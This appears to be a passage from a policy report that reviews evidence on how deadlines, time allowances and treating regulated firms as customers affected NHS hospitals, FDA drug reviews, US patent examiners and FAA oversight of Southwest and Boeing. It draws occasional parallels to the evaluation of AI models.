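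Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients whose wait would exceed the limit unless they were treated within the quarter. A hospital under heavy pressure (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (at the 10th). It also made about 70 more suspensions and 180 more removals from the waiting list. A suspension stops the count of waiting time for a patient recorded as unfit or unavailable for treatment. There can be good reasons for suspensions and removals, such as a patient having died or had the operation elsewhere, but it is hard to see why those reasons would become more common as a deadline approaches.

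Pressure had no detectable effect on deaths. This is evidence against serious harm, but it also casts doubt on whether the targets caused the fall in deaths relative to Scotland. Propper and colleagues concluded that the suspensions and removals probably either reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect patients' health overall. They conceded that their measures covered only people whom hospitals treated, and some of those removed from the lists may never have received hospital treatment.

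### Four hours in the emergency department

Kelman and Friedman (2009) made the most direct search for side effects in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*. They used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 to look for output distortion and gaming under the four-hour limit. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

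Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target distorted medical decisions but that patients did better anyway. Departures from emergency departments pile up just before the four-hour mark. They used cases well away from that mark to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the target, and attributed the difference to the target. They estimated that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. They also estimated that mortality fell by 14 per cent.

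That is a large effect for 21 minutes, and it might have come from the extra treatment and admissions rather than the time saved. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, argues that time mattered because deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and diseases of the blood vessels, who need quick treatment. There was no effect for several cancers, where a few minutes make little difference. This pattern supports the institute's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a stroke patient may also benefit from more tests. Every English hospital had the same limit, so none could serve as a control, and the estimate therefore also depends on a hypothetical distribution of waits.

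Even so, the result counts against treating bunching at a deadline as proof of harm. Bevan and Hood had listed the peak at four hours among the signs of gaming, but the same deadline was probably saving lives. Together with Kelman and Friedman's findings, this result is strong evidence against Fisher's "iron predictability".

### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of the targets often cite Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust in the English Midlands. Between 2005 and 2009, staff there left patients in soiled bedding, put water out of their reach and failed to help people who could not feed themselves. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2013. He held the trust's board responsible for tolerating poor care. He attributed its failure partly to a focus on meeting national access targets, which were mostly limits on waiting, as well as on balancing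 the budget and winning foundation status, which gave a trust more independence from ministers. He also criticised the many regulators and supervisory bodies that failed for years to catch the problem.

Francis investigated this hospital because it had failed, so his findings show that such a failure is possible but not how common it was. No one can say how much of the neglect the waiting targets caused, because the board was also trying to save money, and a hospital short of nurses can provide terrible care even without targets.

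Mid Staffordshire is more informative about those responsible for oversight. Years before the inquiry, Bevan and Hood had warned that a three-star trust could contain a "scandalously poor clinical service" and a zero-star trust an excellent one. They cited a study of adult critical care that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its treatment. The star rating was an evaluator's verdict, and a patient who took three stars as a sign of good intensive care was falsely reassured.

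### Why the findings differ

The studies contradict one another less than they first appear to. Bevan and Hood relied on inquiries, surveys and spot checks, which uncover practices at particular trusts. Propper and colleagues, like Kelman and Friedman, looked for patterns across a whole country. Twenty-five people going blind at one hospital would not change a national death rate, and what happened there is weak evidence about other hospitals. The targets may well have helped most patients and seriously harmed a few.

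The studies also measured waits from different starting points. Propper and colleagues counted from the day a doctor decided to admit the patient. Their count includes time when a patient was suspended from the list, but it misses any earlier waiting. Marques and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), looked at hospital records from 2006 to 2009 and found that official waits had fallen drastically while the total time patients spent waiting in secondary care had not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before the hospital put them on the list. If this was already happening before 2004, the 13 days are an overestimate. But starting the count later can't explain an 11 per cent rise in admissions, so at least part of the gain was probably real.

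The period studied also matters, because most of Bevan and Hood's examples come from the first few years, when managers had to produce results quickly, whereas Kelman and Friedman's data begin in 2003. Propper and colleagues suggest that hospitals had time to reorganise properly because ministers announced the limits years ahead, and that extra money made this easier. But the Wiltshire ambulance records and the longer work-up periods are both from the later years, so gaming was not only an early problem.

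The most important factor is probably how closely each target tracked the patient's welfare. A patient with sepsis benefits directly from a shorter wait. The eight-minute target also had a medical rationale. In Scottish data from the 1990s, only 6 per cent of cardiac arrest patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that arriving in eight minutes or less would have raised this to between 8 and 10 per cent. But eight minutes is not a medical threshold, and inspectors heard a common complaint that a crew who arrived at 8.01 minutes and saved the patient had officially failed. At the eye clinic, the target covered the wrong appointments, because the patients in most danger were already under the clinic's care.

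### Waiting patients and missed hazards

Patients know roughly how long they spent in an emergency department, so a survey could cast doubt on the official figure of 96 per cent. They can also complain about long waits, tell a newspaper or vote accordingly. Deaths are hard for a hospital to hide, and many that an emergency department could have prevented happen within days, so researchers could check whether faster treatment was worse.

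An evaluating body usually has neither safeguard. If an examiner meets a deadline by approving a product without investigating an odd reading, nobody is left waiting or has a reason to complain. Even the examiner may not learn what the reading meant until the product hurts someone.

Speed also matters less to an examiner than to an emergency doctor. Treating a stroke quickly is part of treating it well, so a target for speed also encourages good care, which is the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A prompt verdict is useful to whoever is waiting for it, but finishing sooner seldom makes the verdict more accurate.

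The eye clinic is the hospital example most like an evaluating body with a throughput target. Follow-up appointments are partly meant to find damage that patients haven't noticed yet, and the clinic's official figures improved while it left those checks undone. The harm could be counted only because staff filled in clinical incident forms.

Bevan and Hood recommended independent audits of performance data, random visits, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would measure. They valued visits partly because staff talk to inspectors, and noted that nursing-home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off. Whoever checks an evaluating body will need such tips more than the ambulance inspectors did, because a test that an examiner decided not to run produces no data. Every ambulance call left a time on record, so false times showed up as a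 spike on a graph. The surest way to find out what a skipped test would have shown is to run it.

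## Review deadlines at the US drug and patent offices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the Patent and Trademark Office decides which inventions deserve a patent. Both are evaluators that have long worked to speed targets. Researchers can also check their decisions years later, because dangerous drugs eventually injure people and foreign patent offices often examine the same inventions.

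### Fees in exchange for deadlines

From the 1970s, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress, drug companies and patients' groups. Companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA would decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for standard drugs, reduced to 10 after 1997, and six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments.

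Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average could stay above the deadline partly because the FDA also meets a deadline when it sends an application back to the company for more work. No law forces the agency to decide on time, but missing its goals put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, and those fees paid its reviewers. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that everyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the damage from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to emerge.

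The FDA met its review deadlines at "sky-high" rates for more than a decade before missed dates became common again in the early 2020s, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder*.

### Approvals in the last two months

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved earlier or later in the review. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before a deadline. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the maker would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

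FDA officials Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied in the same journal that year, challenging the data and the robustness of the result. Carpenter's team corrected its data, and in the 2012 article Carpenter returned to the question with a longer sample and new co-authors.

The first half of that article presents strong evidence about the timing of approvals. Carpenter and colleagues used records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month. For standard drugs, approvals surged in the twelfth month when the limit was 12 months, and in the tenth month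 after the limit changed to 10. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

The second half, on safety, covers 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. Official safety alerts were also significantly more common for these drugs. The odds that the maker would discontinue one of the drug's forms were 1.5 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate of 6.9 is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32.

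Drugs approved close to the deadline could have more safety problems even if nobody rushed, because difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers can approve a drug early if its trial data are clean, but they may argue about worrying data until the deadline arrives. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the year, the company's record, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, and they repeated the analysis on matched groups of similar drugs. None of these controls measures how worried the reviewers were.

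They also suggested that deadlines might do harm by rushing the end of a review, when the FDA settles a drug's label, including its doses and warnings, and often consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff worried that deadlines made them hurry this stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs had been. There is weaker evidence that committees also saw fewer of the drugs approved just before a deadline, since the result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If the harm comes from the label, some of the later warnings may concern drugs that the FDA was right to approve but labeled badly.

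Two of the officials who had replied in 2008, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then joined Schick to dispute the new version in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the 2012 data set contained "several clear errors" and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. With cleaned data and plausible controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli were defending their own agency's record, but the agency also knows its own files best, and a result that rests on so few withdrawals could easily depend on how a handful of drugs were classified.

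*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Downing et al., 2017) covers all 222 new drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third of them later had a safety event. The rate was 1.9 times as high for products approved near a deadline, which supports Carpenter's side of the dispute. Yet it was less than half as high for products reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone does not seem dangerous. Deadlines may do harm only when they cut short an argument that needed more time, or easy drugs may be both quicker to review and safer, and the figures fit either explanation.

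### December

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6 per cent of their approvals in December, compared with about 8.5 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia.

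None of these dates is an official deadline. The FDA's financial year, for instance, ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break, and that they lean towards approval because an agency's output is visible immediately, while its mistakes take longer to appear. The December surge was larger when a regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year.

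Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. They were no more novel or complicated than other drugs, as far as Cohen and colleagues could measure, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December review. The difficulty of reviewing the drugs is therefore a less convincing explanation for the harm than it is for drugs approved near a legal deadline. The outcome measure is worse, though, because a drug that more people take will have more reports of harm, and the main comparison could adjust for use only roughly. Cohen and colleagues' rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year also leaves out any patients who lived longer because a drug arrived sooner.

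If the finding is right, it complicates the case against formal targets. Even with no quota to meet, reviewers bunched their decisions and probably took less care over them, so abolishing the 1992 deadlines would not have removed the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second review.

### What faster approval was worth

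Delay also harms patients, some of whom die waiting for a drug that works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the first two versions of the fee law were worth $14 billion to $31 billion. Patients received $7 billion to $20 billion of this and drug companies the rest. At $100,000 for a year of life, one of the values they used, the total equals 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. By comparison, they estimated that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

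The benefit in life-years was converted from a dollar figure that includes company profits. Counting only the patients' share gives 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which still exceeds the estimated harm.

The estimate of harm is more doubtful, because it relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies choose to send to the FDA, and such reports miss most adverse reactions. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004 after it was found to cause heart attacks, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues, who studied members of a large Californian health plan, estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks nationwide and that 44 per cent of them were fatal. Even the lower figure means almost 39,000 deaths. If each death took 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone took over 600,000 years of life, about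 twice their highest estimate of the benefits of the whole policy.

A senior FDA official dismissed the higher death toll as the product of a mathematical model. A slower review also may not have kept Vioxx off the market, in which case most of those deaths should not count against the deadlines. The balance of benefit and harm therefore depends heavily on what would have happened under a slower review, which nobody can observe. Even if a regulator is right about nearly every drug, a mistake about one popular drug can cancel out all the gains.

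Philipson and colleagues could be right about the law even if Carpenter is right about the deadlines. The fees paid for reviewers as well as faster decisions, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Extra staff can shorten the wait for every drug without making any review less careful, whereas a deadline adds pressure only to reviews that are still unfinished when it approaches.

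### Nineteen hours for a patent

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. One earlier document that covers the invention is enough to show that it is not new. Showing that it is obvious usually takes longer, because the examiner has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

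Patent examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on each application, including time spent answering the applicant's arguments. The office sets an allowance for each technical field and checks every two weeks whether examiners are keeping up. It has barely changed the allowances since 1976, apart from adding two hours to each in 2010. In a consultant's report for the office that year, a junior examiner said it felt like "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what was right.

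Each promotion through the government pay grades also cuts an examiner's time allowance by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, so an examiner at grade 14 gets about half as long as one at grade 7 for the same application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) treat these promotions as a natural experiment, in which ordinary events change one factor much as a researcher would in a trial.

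Frakes and Wasserman collected the records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and used freedom of information requests to find the grades of about 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so an examiner who had always been lenient could not distort the result. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so a newly promoted examiner does not receive better inventions. As a check, they found that two things an examiner cannot influence, the applicant's size and whether it had already applied abroad, changed little with promotion.

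| Grade | Hours for an artificial intelligence application | Hours for a compound tool | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | The same, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
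| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The office granted 68 per cent of all these applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as many hours as a grade 7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

Promotion brings examiners more pay as well as less time per application, but pay rises within a grade did not raise their grant rates. If anything, examiners who stayed at one grade became stricter over the years. At grade 14, the grant rate jumped on promotion, then fell by more than five percentage points by the ninth year. Examiners seem to learn to work within the shorter allowance, so some of the loss of scrutiny is temporary.

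Reduced supervision is a more serious rival explanation, since examiners at the top two steps in the table can sign some or all of their own decisions and might make less effort when they are less closely watched. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Rejections for obviousness, which take more time, declined most, and an examiner who had stopped caring would have little reason to cut back on these in particular. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they were searching less.

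### Were the extra patents bad ones?

Granting more patents is a problem only if examiners should have rejected the additional applications. Applicants often seek protection in Europe and Japan too, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend much more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman compared about 172,000 American patents with the foreign offices' decisions on the same inventions. As examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14, the share of their patents that both foreign offices also accepted fell by 7 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. If the number of patents grows while their average quality drops, the additional patents must be worse on average than the others.

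Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that this does not prove the extra patents were invalid. The European and Japanese offices make mistakes too, and applicants seek foreign protection for only some inventions. Their later work examined challenges to patents within the United States and again found more mistakes among the extra patents. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, applicants were no more likely to appeal when a hurried examiner turned them down. Hurried examiners appear to err mainly by granting patents they should have refused.

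Scholars disagree about whether the patent office should spend more on examination. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that cheap examination is sensible because most patents are never licensed or litigated, and courts can look carefully at the few that matter. Frakes and Wasserman disagree, and in 2019 they took their case to congressional staff. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* reports their estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. According to Jotwell, they put the cost of the extra effort at $660 million a year and the savings at over $900 million, from lower legal and application costs alone. If those figures are roughly right, the short time allowances cost more than they save, but most of the savings from longer examination would go to companies that avoid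 lawsuits and would not appear in the office's accounts.

### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

The patent study has a much stronger design than the drug studies. It follows the same examiners as their time allowance changes, their work is assigned more or less at random, and it covers over a million decisions. In the drug studies, whether a review runs up to its deadline depends partly on what reviewers find, so the timing is not random. The drug studies have a better measure of mistakes, since an injured patient is stronger evidence of a mistake than a disagreement between patent offices. However, many of the warnings that count as safety problems are issued when the FDA decides to issue them.

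The FDA's record bears mainly on the prediction of threshold effects. Decisions clearly bunch at the deadline, but the evidence that the bunched decisions turn out worse is suggestive and disputed. The patent office is a clear case of output distortion, with foreign examiners performing something close to a back-check. It also gives some support to the prediction that pressure narrows an examiner's scope, because use of the most laborious ground for rejection fell most, although examiners never stopped using it. Neither set of studies tests whether reviewers come to rely on an organisation's procedures instead of examining its product.

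The prediction that evaluators will be lenient towards whoever pays them is harder to assess. Drug companies fund their own reviews, but they cannot take an application to a rival regulator, and the studies do not separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines. The patent office also relies on fees. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group that published Frakes and Wasserman's reform proposals, describes a fee schedule that gives the office a financial incentive to grant patents when its income falls short. That schedule is the same for examiners of every grade, so it cannot explain the growth in grants after promotion.

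That cause is probably the legal presumption in the applicant's favour. A patent examiner has to justify a rejection but can grant a patent with almost no explanation, so examiners with less time grant more patents. If the law required them to justify every grant and let them refuse without giving reasons, examiners short of time would probably refuse too many applications. When an evaluator has little time to test an AI model, the verdict that takes the least work is usually that the tests found nothing.

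## The US aviation regulator and the airlines it called customers

Reviewers at the drug and patent offices work to deadlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and inspects airlines in the United States, is a test case for another commercial metric, client satisfaction. In 2003 it began to treat the companies it regulated as customers and promised them a way to contest its inspectors' decisions. Five years later, Congress was asking whether this approach had helped an airline keep flying aircraft that should have been grounded.

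### The Customer Service Initiative

The FAA (2003) announced its Customer Service Initiative that April under the slogan "Good Customer Service = Good Business Practice". It was proud to be the most improved agency in government in the 2002 American Customer Satisfaction Index, having gained nine points. Customers could now request a review of any inspector's decision "without fear of retribution", and every regional and field office would display the names and telephone numbers of the managers to contact. Staff also received a wallet card which, according to AVweb's *…Provides Tools Of The Customer-Friendly Trade…*, was for checking whether they had considered the customer's perspective as well as the FAA's.

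The FAA defined its customers as the people and companies that requested certificates, information or other services from it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) links this policy to the FAA's adoption of ISO 9001, an international quality management standard that requires an organisation to satisfy its customers. FAA inspectors deal with airlines on behalf of passengers, but passengers rarely request anything from the agency, so the policy was geared to the airlines.

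AviationPros' *FAA's Consistency and Standardization Initiative* describes how an airline could appeal an inspector's decision. The airline first tried to settle the disagreement with the inspector's manager. It could then appeal to the head of the field office, the regional office, a director at headquarters and finally the associate administrator for aviation safety. It had to support its case with documents. For example, if an office demanded that a manual include something no regulation required, the airline had to cite the relevant regulation.

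The FAA had a sensible reason for offering appeals, since inspectors in different offices interpreted the same rules differently. But like the complaints in Prendergast's model, the appeals could correct only decisions that were too strict.

### Missed inspections at Southwest

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks. Under a 2004 airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order, they had to inspect certain parts of the fuselage every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. An airline that misses such an inspection must ground the aircraft, and an FAA inspector who learns of the lapse must make sure it does.

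Bobby Boutris was an inspector in the FAA office that oversaw Southwest Airlines. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), he said he had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance with directives since 2003, and that his supervisor had repeatedly stopped him from taking formal action. In January 2007 the supervisor assigned him to examine how the airline managed directives. Southwest managers asked for a different inspector, but Boutris kept the job after complaining to the head of the office. In late February he told the airline that he would also check some aircraft records, and the two sides agreed to start on 15 March.

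Calvin Scovel, then the Transportation Department's inspector general (its internal watchdog), described what happened next in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008).

- On 14 March Southwest discovered that it had missed fuselage inspections. It told Boutris's supervisor the next day. Boutris believed that his coming visit had prompted the airline to look.
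- The supervisor did not ground the aircraft. He encouraged Southwest to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which spares an airline a fine if it reports a violation promptly, stops it at once and fixes the cause.
- On 19 March Southwest filed its report, which stated that the violation had stopped, although the aircraft were still flying with the supervisor's permission.
- On 22 March Boutris saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway airport repairing a crack in one of the aircraft. It had carried passengers the day before.
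- On 23 March Southwest said that it had finished the inspections. Five aircraft had cracks, or six by Boutris's count.

The 46 aircraft made 1,451 flights after Southwest first told the FAA about them, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Altogether, they made about 61,000 flights in violation of the directive over up to nine months.

None of them crashed, but this is weak evidence that the flights were safe. If each flight had carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, the airline would have had a 54 per cent chance of flying all 61,000 without one. About 735 million people flew in the United States in 2007. At 100 passengers a flight, the same risk on every US flight would have caused more than 70 disasters a year.

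After Boutris reported his findings, someone made an anonymous complaint against him, which the head of his office understood had come from a Southwest representative. The FAA took Boutris off his oversight duties for five months while investigators looked into the complaint, which they never substantiated. The supervisor moved to another FAA office. He later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft, but said he had felt that "politically" doing so "would have negative consequences for the FAA".

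The agency had received warnings about this supervisor for years. In late 2005 an internal review found five cases in which he had sent Southwest a mild letter instead of starting enforcement action. After the scandal, the transportation secretary commissioned a review, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008). It concluded that FAA managers had mistaken a dispute about how to regulate for a clash of personalities, which they had tried to fix with team-building exercises.

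### The hearing and the change of words

Boutris took his evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, and the House committee held its hearing in April 2008. Its chairman, James Oberstar, was astonished by the definition of the FAA's customers on the agency's website. "Airlines are not customers," he said. Boutris testified that Southwest managers had threatened to have him removed with a phone call, and that airlines "constantly remind us that they are the customer". Airlines could also use a customer feedback line to praise inspectors who went along with them. He compared this to a speeding driver telling a police officer that customers can't get tickets. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* reports that the FAA's safety chief, Nicholas Sabatini, apologised to the committee and to the public.

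In June the inspector general's office concluded that the local FAA office had developed "an overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest, and that the agency's definition of its customer appeared to have had a "pervasively negative, although unintended, impact" on oversight. The FAA accepted six of the inspector general's eight recommendations, including a written commitment to the flying public as a primary beneficiary of inspections. It refused to rotate supervisors between offices, arguing that moving everyone every three years would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone and $129 million for all inspectors, and that families would have to relocate. It also declined to create an independent body to investigate safety concerns raised by its staff, and offered a new internal reporting system instead. The inspector general called this response unacceptable.

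Randy Babbitt, a member of the panel that wrote *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*, took over the FAA in 2009. In September of that year he announced that it would stop calling airlines customers. The new word was "stakeholder", according to AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* (2009). He also created an office to handle whistleblowers' complaints, and two months later the FAA proposed a rule restricting airlines' use of its former inspectors. The appeals process continued as the Consistency and Standardization Initiative. The FAA's *FY 2009 Performance and Accountability Report* still described the agency as "responsive to our customers and accountable to the flying public".

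### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. In 2005 it set up a broader system, Organization Designation Authorization. Under it, a manufacturer such as Boeing maintains a unit of its own employees, known as authorized representatives, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and review new or safety-critical ones itself.

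This goes further than having a company pay its outside auditor, because the examiner is a permanent employee of the company being examined. AI companies have begun to give some outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, but those evaluators still work for someone else.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design, in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, new flight-control software called MCAS, acting on readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

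*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the same House committee, found that several authorized representatives knew important safety information but did not pass it to the FAA. Some raised their concerns inside Boeing, but no rule required them to tell the regulator. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. The report gives figures from two surveys, one by Boeing in 2016 and one by an FAA contractor that reported in 2020.

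| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorized representatives | They had experienced "undue pressure" | 39% |
| FAA aviation safety staff | The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | 43% |
| FAA aircraft certification staff | The same | 54% |
| FAA aircraft certification staff | Outside influence on the agency is too strong and affects safety | 56% |

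Boeing's survey is the stronger evidence of the two, because the company asked its own staff before either crash, while FAA staff gave their views afterward, when criticism of delegation was widespread. But Boeing's survey does not show how often the pressure changed a decision, and the committee did not examine other manufacturers for comparison.

Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reached some of the same conclusions. It found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough, and that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after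 the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process; the MAX's certificate therefore gave false assurance even though the paperwork was largely in order.

### Did calling airlines customers cause the trouble?

Boutris's testimony is the best evidence that it did. He described airline staff using the word to resist inspection, and the FAA later confirmed his safety findings. The dates fit less well, because he first clashed with his supervisor over enforcement in the winter of 2003–04 and the appeals process began operating only in February 2004. The partnership programmes that Southwest exploited dated from a 1990s agreement between airlines and the FAA, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *FAA inspectors cozy up to airlines* (2008).

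Airlines also made little use of their right to appeal. Stimpson and colleagues interviewed managers at nine airlines and found that most had used it seldom or never. They thought that the FAA needed an appeals process and had only chosen a bad name for it. Some time after the initiative changed its name, AviationPros put the total at 350 appeals, or fewer than 80 a year nationwide. The low number doesn't show that the policy was harmless, because an inspector who expects trouble may give way before anyone appeals. By Boutris's account, Southwest's managers could get their way just by mentioning a phone call.

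A shortage of staff is a plausible explanation for some of the failures. When Southwest made its disclosure, 21 important inspections of its maintenance system were overdue, and nobody had examined how it managed directives since 1999. In 2005 the inspector general had also found that inspectors at five other large airlines missed 26 per cent of their planned inspections, ranging from 15 per cent at US Airways to 42 per cent at United. A national policy on customers cannot explain such a wide range, but staffing might, though Scovel also found inspectors spending time on low-risk matters such as how Southwest distributed its manuals. A shortage does not explain the failure to ground the 46 aircraft, because the supervisor already knew about them and needed no extra staff to ground them.

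Technical dependence explains the FAA's failure with the MAX much better than its failure with Southwest. Only Boeing fully understood MCAS, and the FAA relied on what the company chose to explain. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the crashes. In the Southwest case, however, the fuselage directive specified exactly when inspections were due, so an inspector could find a violation by checking the airline's records.

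Ordinary regulatory capture seems the most likely main cause at Southwest. Most FAA airline inspectors dealt with a single airline for years at a time, which Stimpson and colleagues identified as a risk. One inspector who had reported to the supervisor left the FAA in 2006 and started at Southwest two weeks later, where he took charge of its compliance with directives and its disclosures to the FAA. His former boss decided whether to accept those disclosures.

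Events after 2009 also point to capture. The FAA certified the MAX eight years after it stopped calling companies customers. New whistleblowers came forward at the office overseeing Southwest, and AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the Transportation Department upheld several of their allegations. Inspectors found dealing with the airline intimidating, 88 used 737s bought abroad had not been properly certified, and senior FAA leaders had interfered with the office between 2018 and 2020.

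This kind of leniency therefore did not require customer language, and removing the language did not cure it. The language probably did make leniency worse in an office that was already too close to its airline, because it gave those who favoured leniency an official justification. The case supports the prediction that examiners grow lenient towards companies that can complain about them. It is much weaker evidence about satisfaction scores, because it involved complaints, threats and career moves, and nobody has shown that the FAA's score in the national index affected any inspection.

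### Why the FAA wants airlines to confess

Regulators have a good reason to cooperate with airlines. Crashes are now so rare that the FAA has to learn from near misses and small faults, and often only the people who made the mistake know about them. By 2008 airlines were making over 100 voluntary disclosures a month. Separate programmes let pilots, mechanics and other staff report safety problems without punishment, and 20 airlines shared flight-recorder data. Stimpson and colleagues found that almost everyone they interviewed in the industry and the FAA thought these programmes were essential. Some airlines told Stimpson's group that staff reports had dropped substantially after the April hearing, because employees no longer trusted the FAA to treat them fairly. Reporting had mostly recovered by September. The drop is only modest evidence that reporting depends on trust, because it lasted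 just a few months and comes from the airlines' own accounts.

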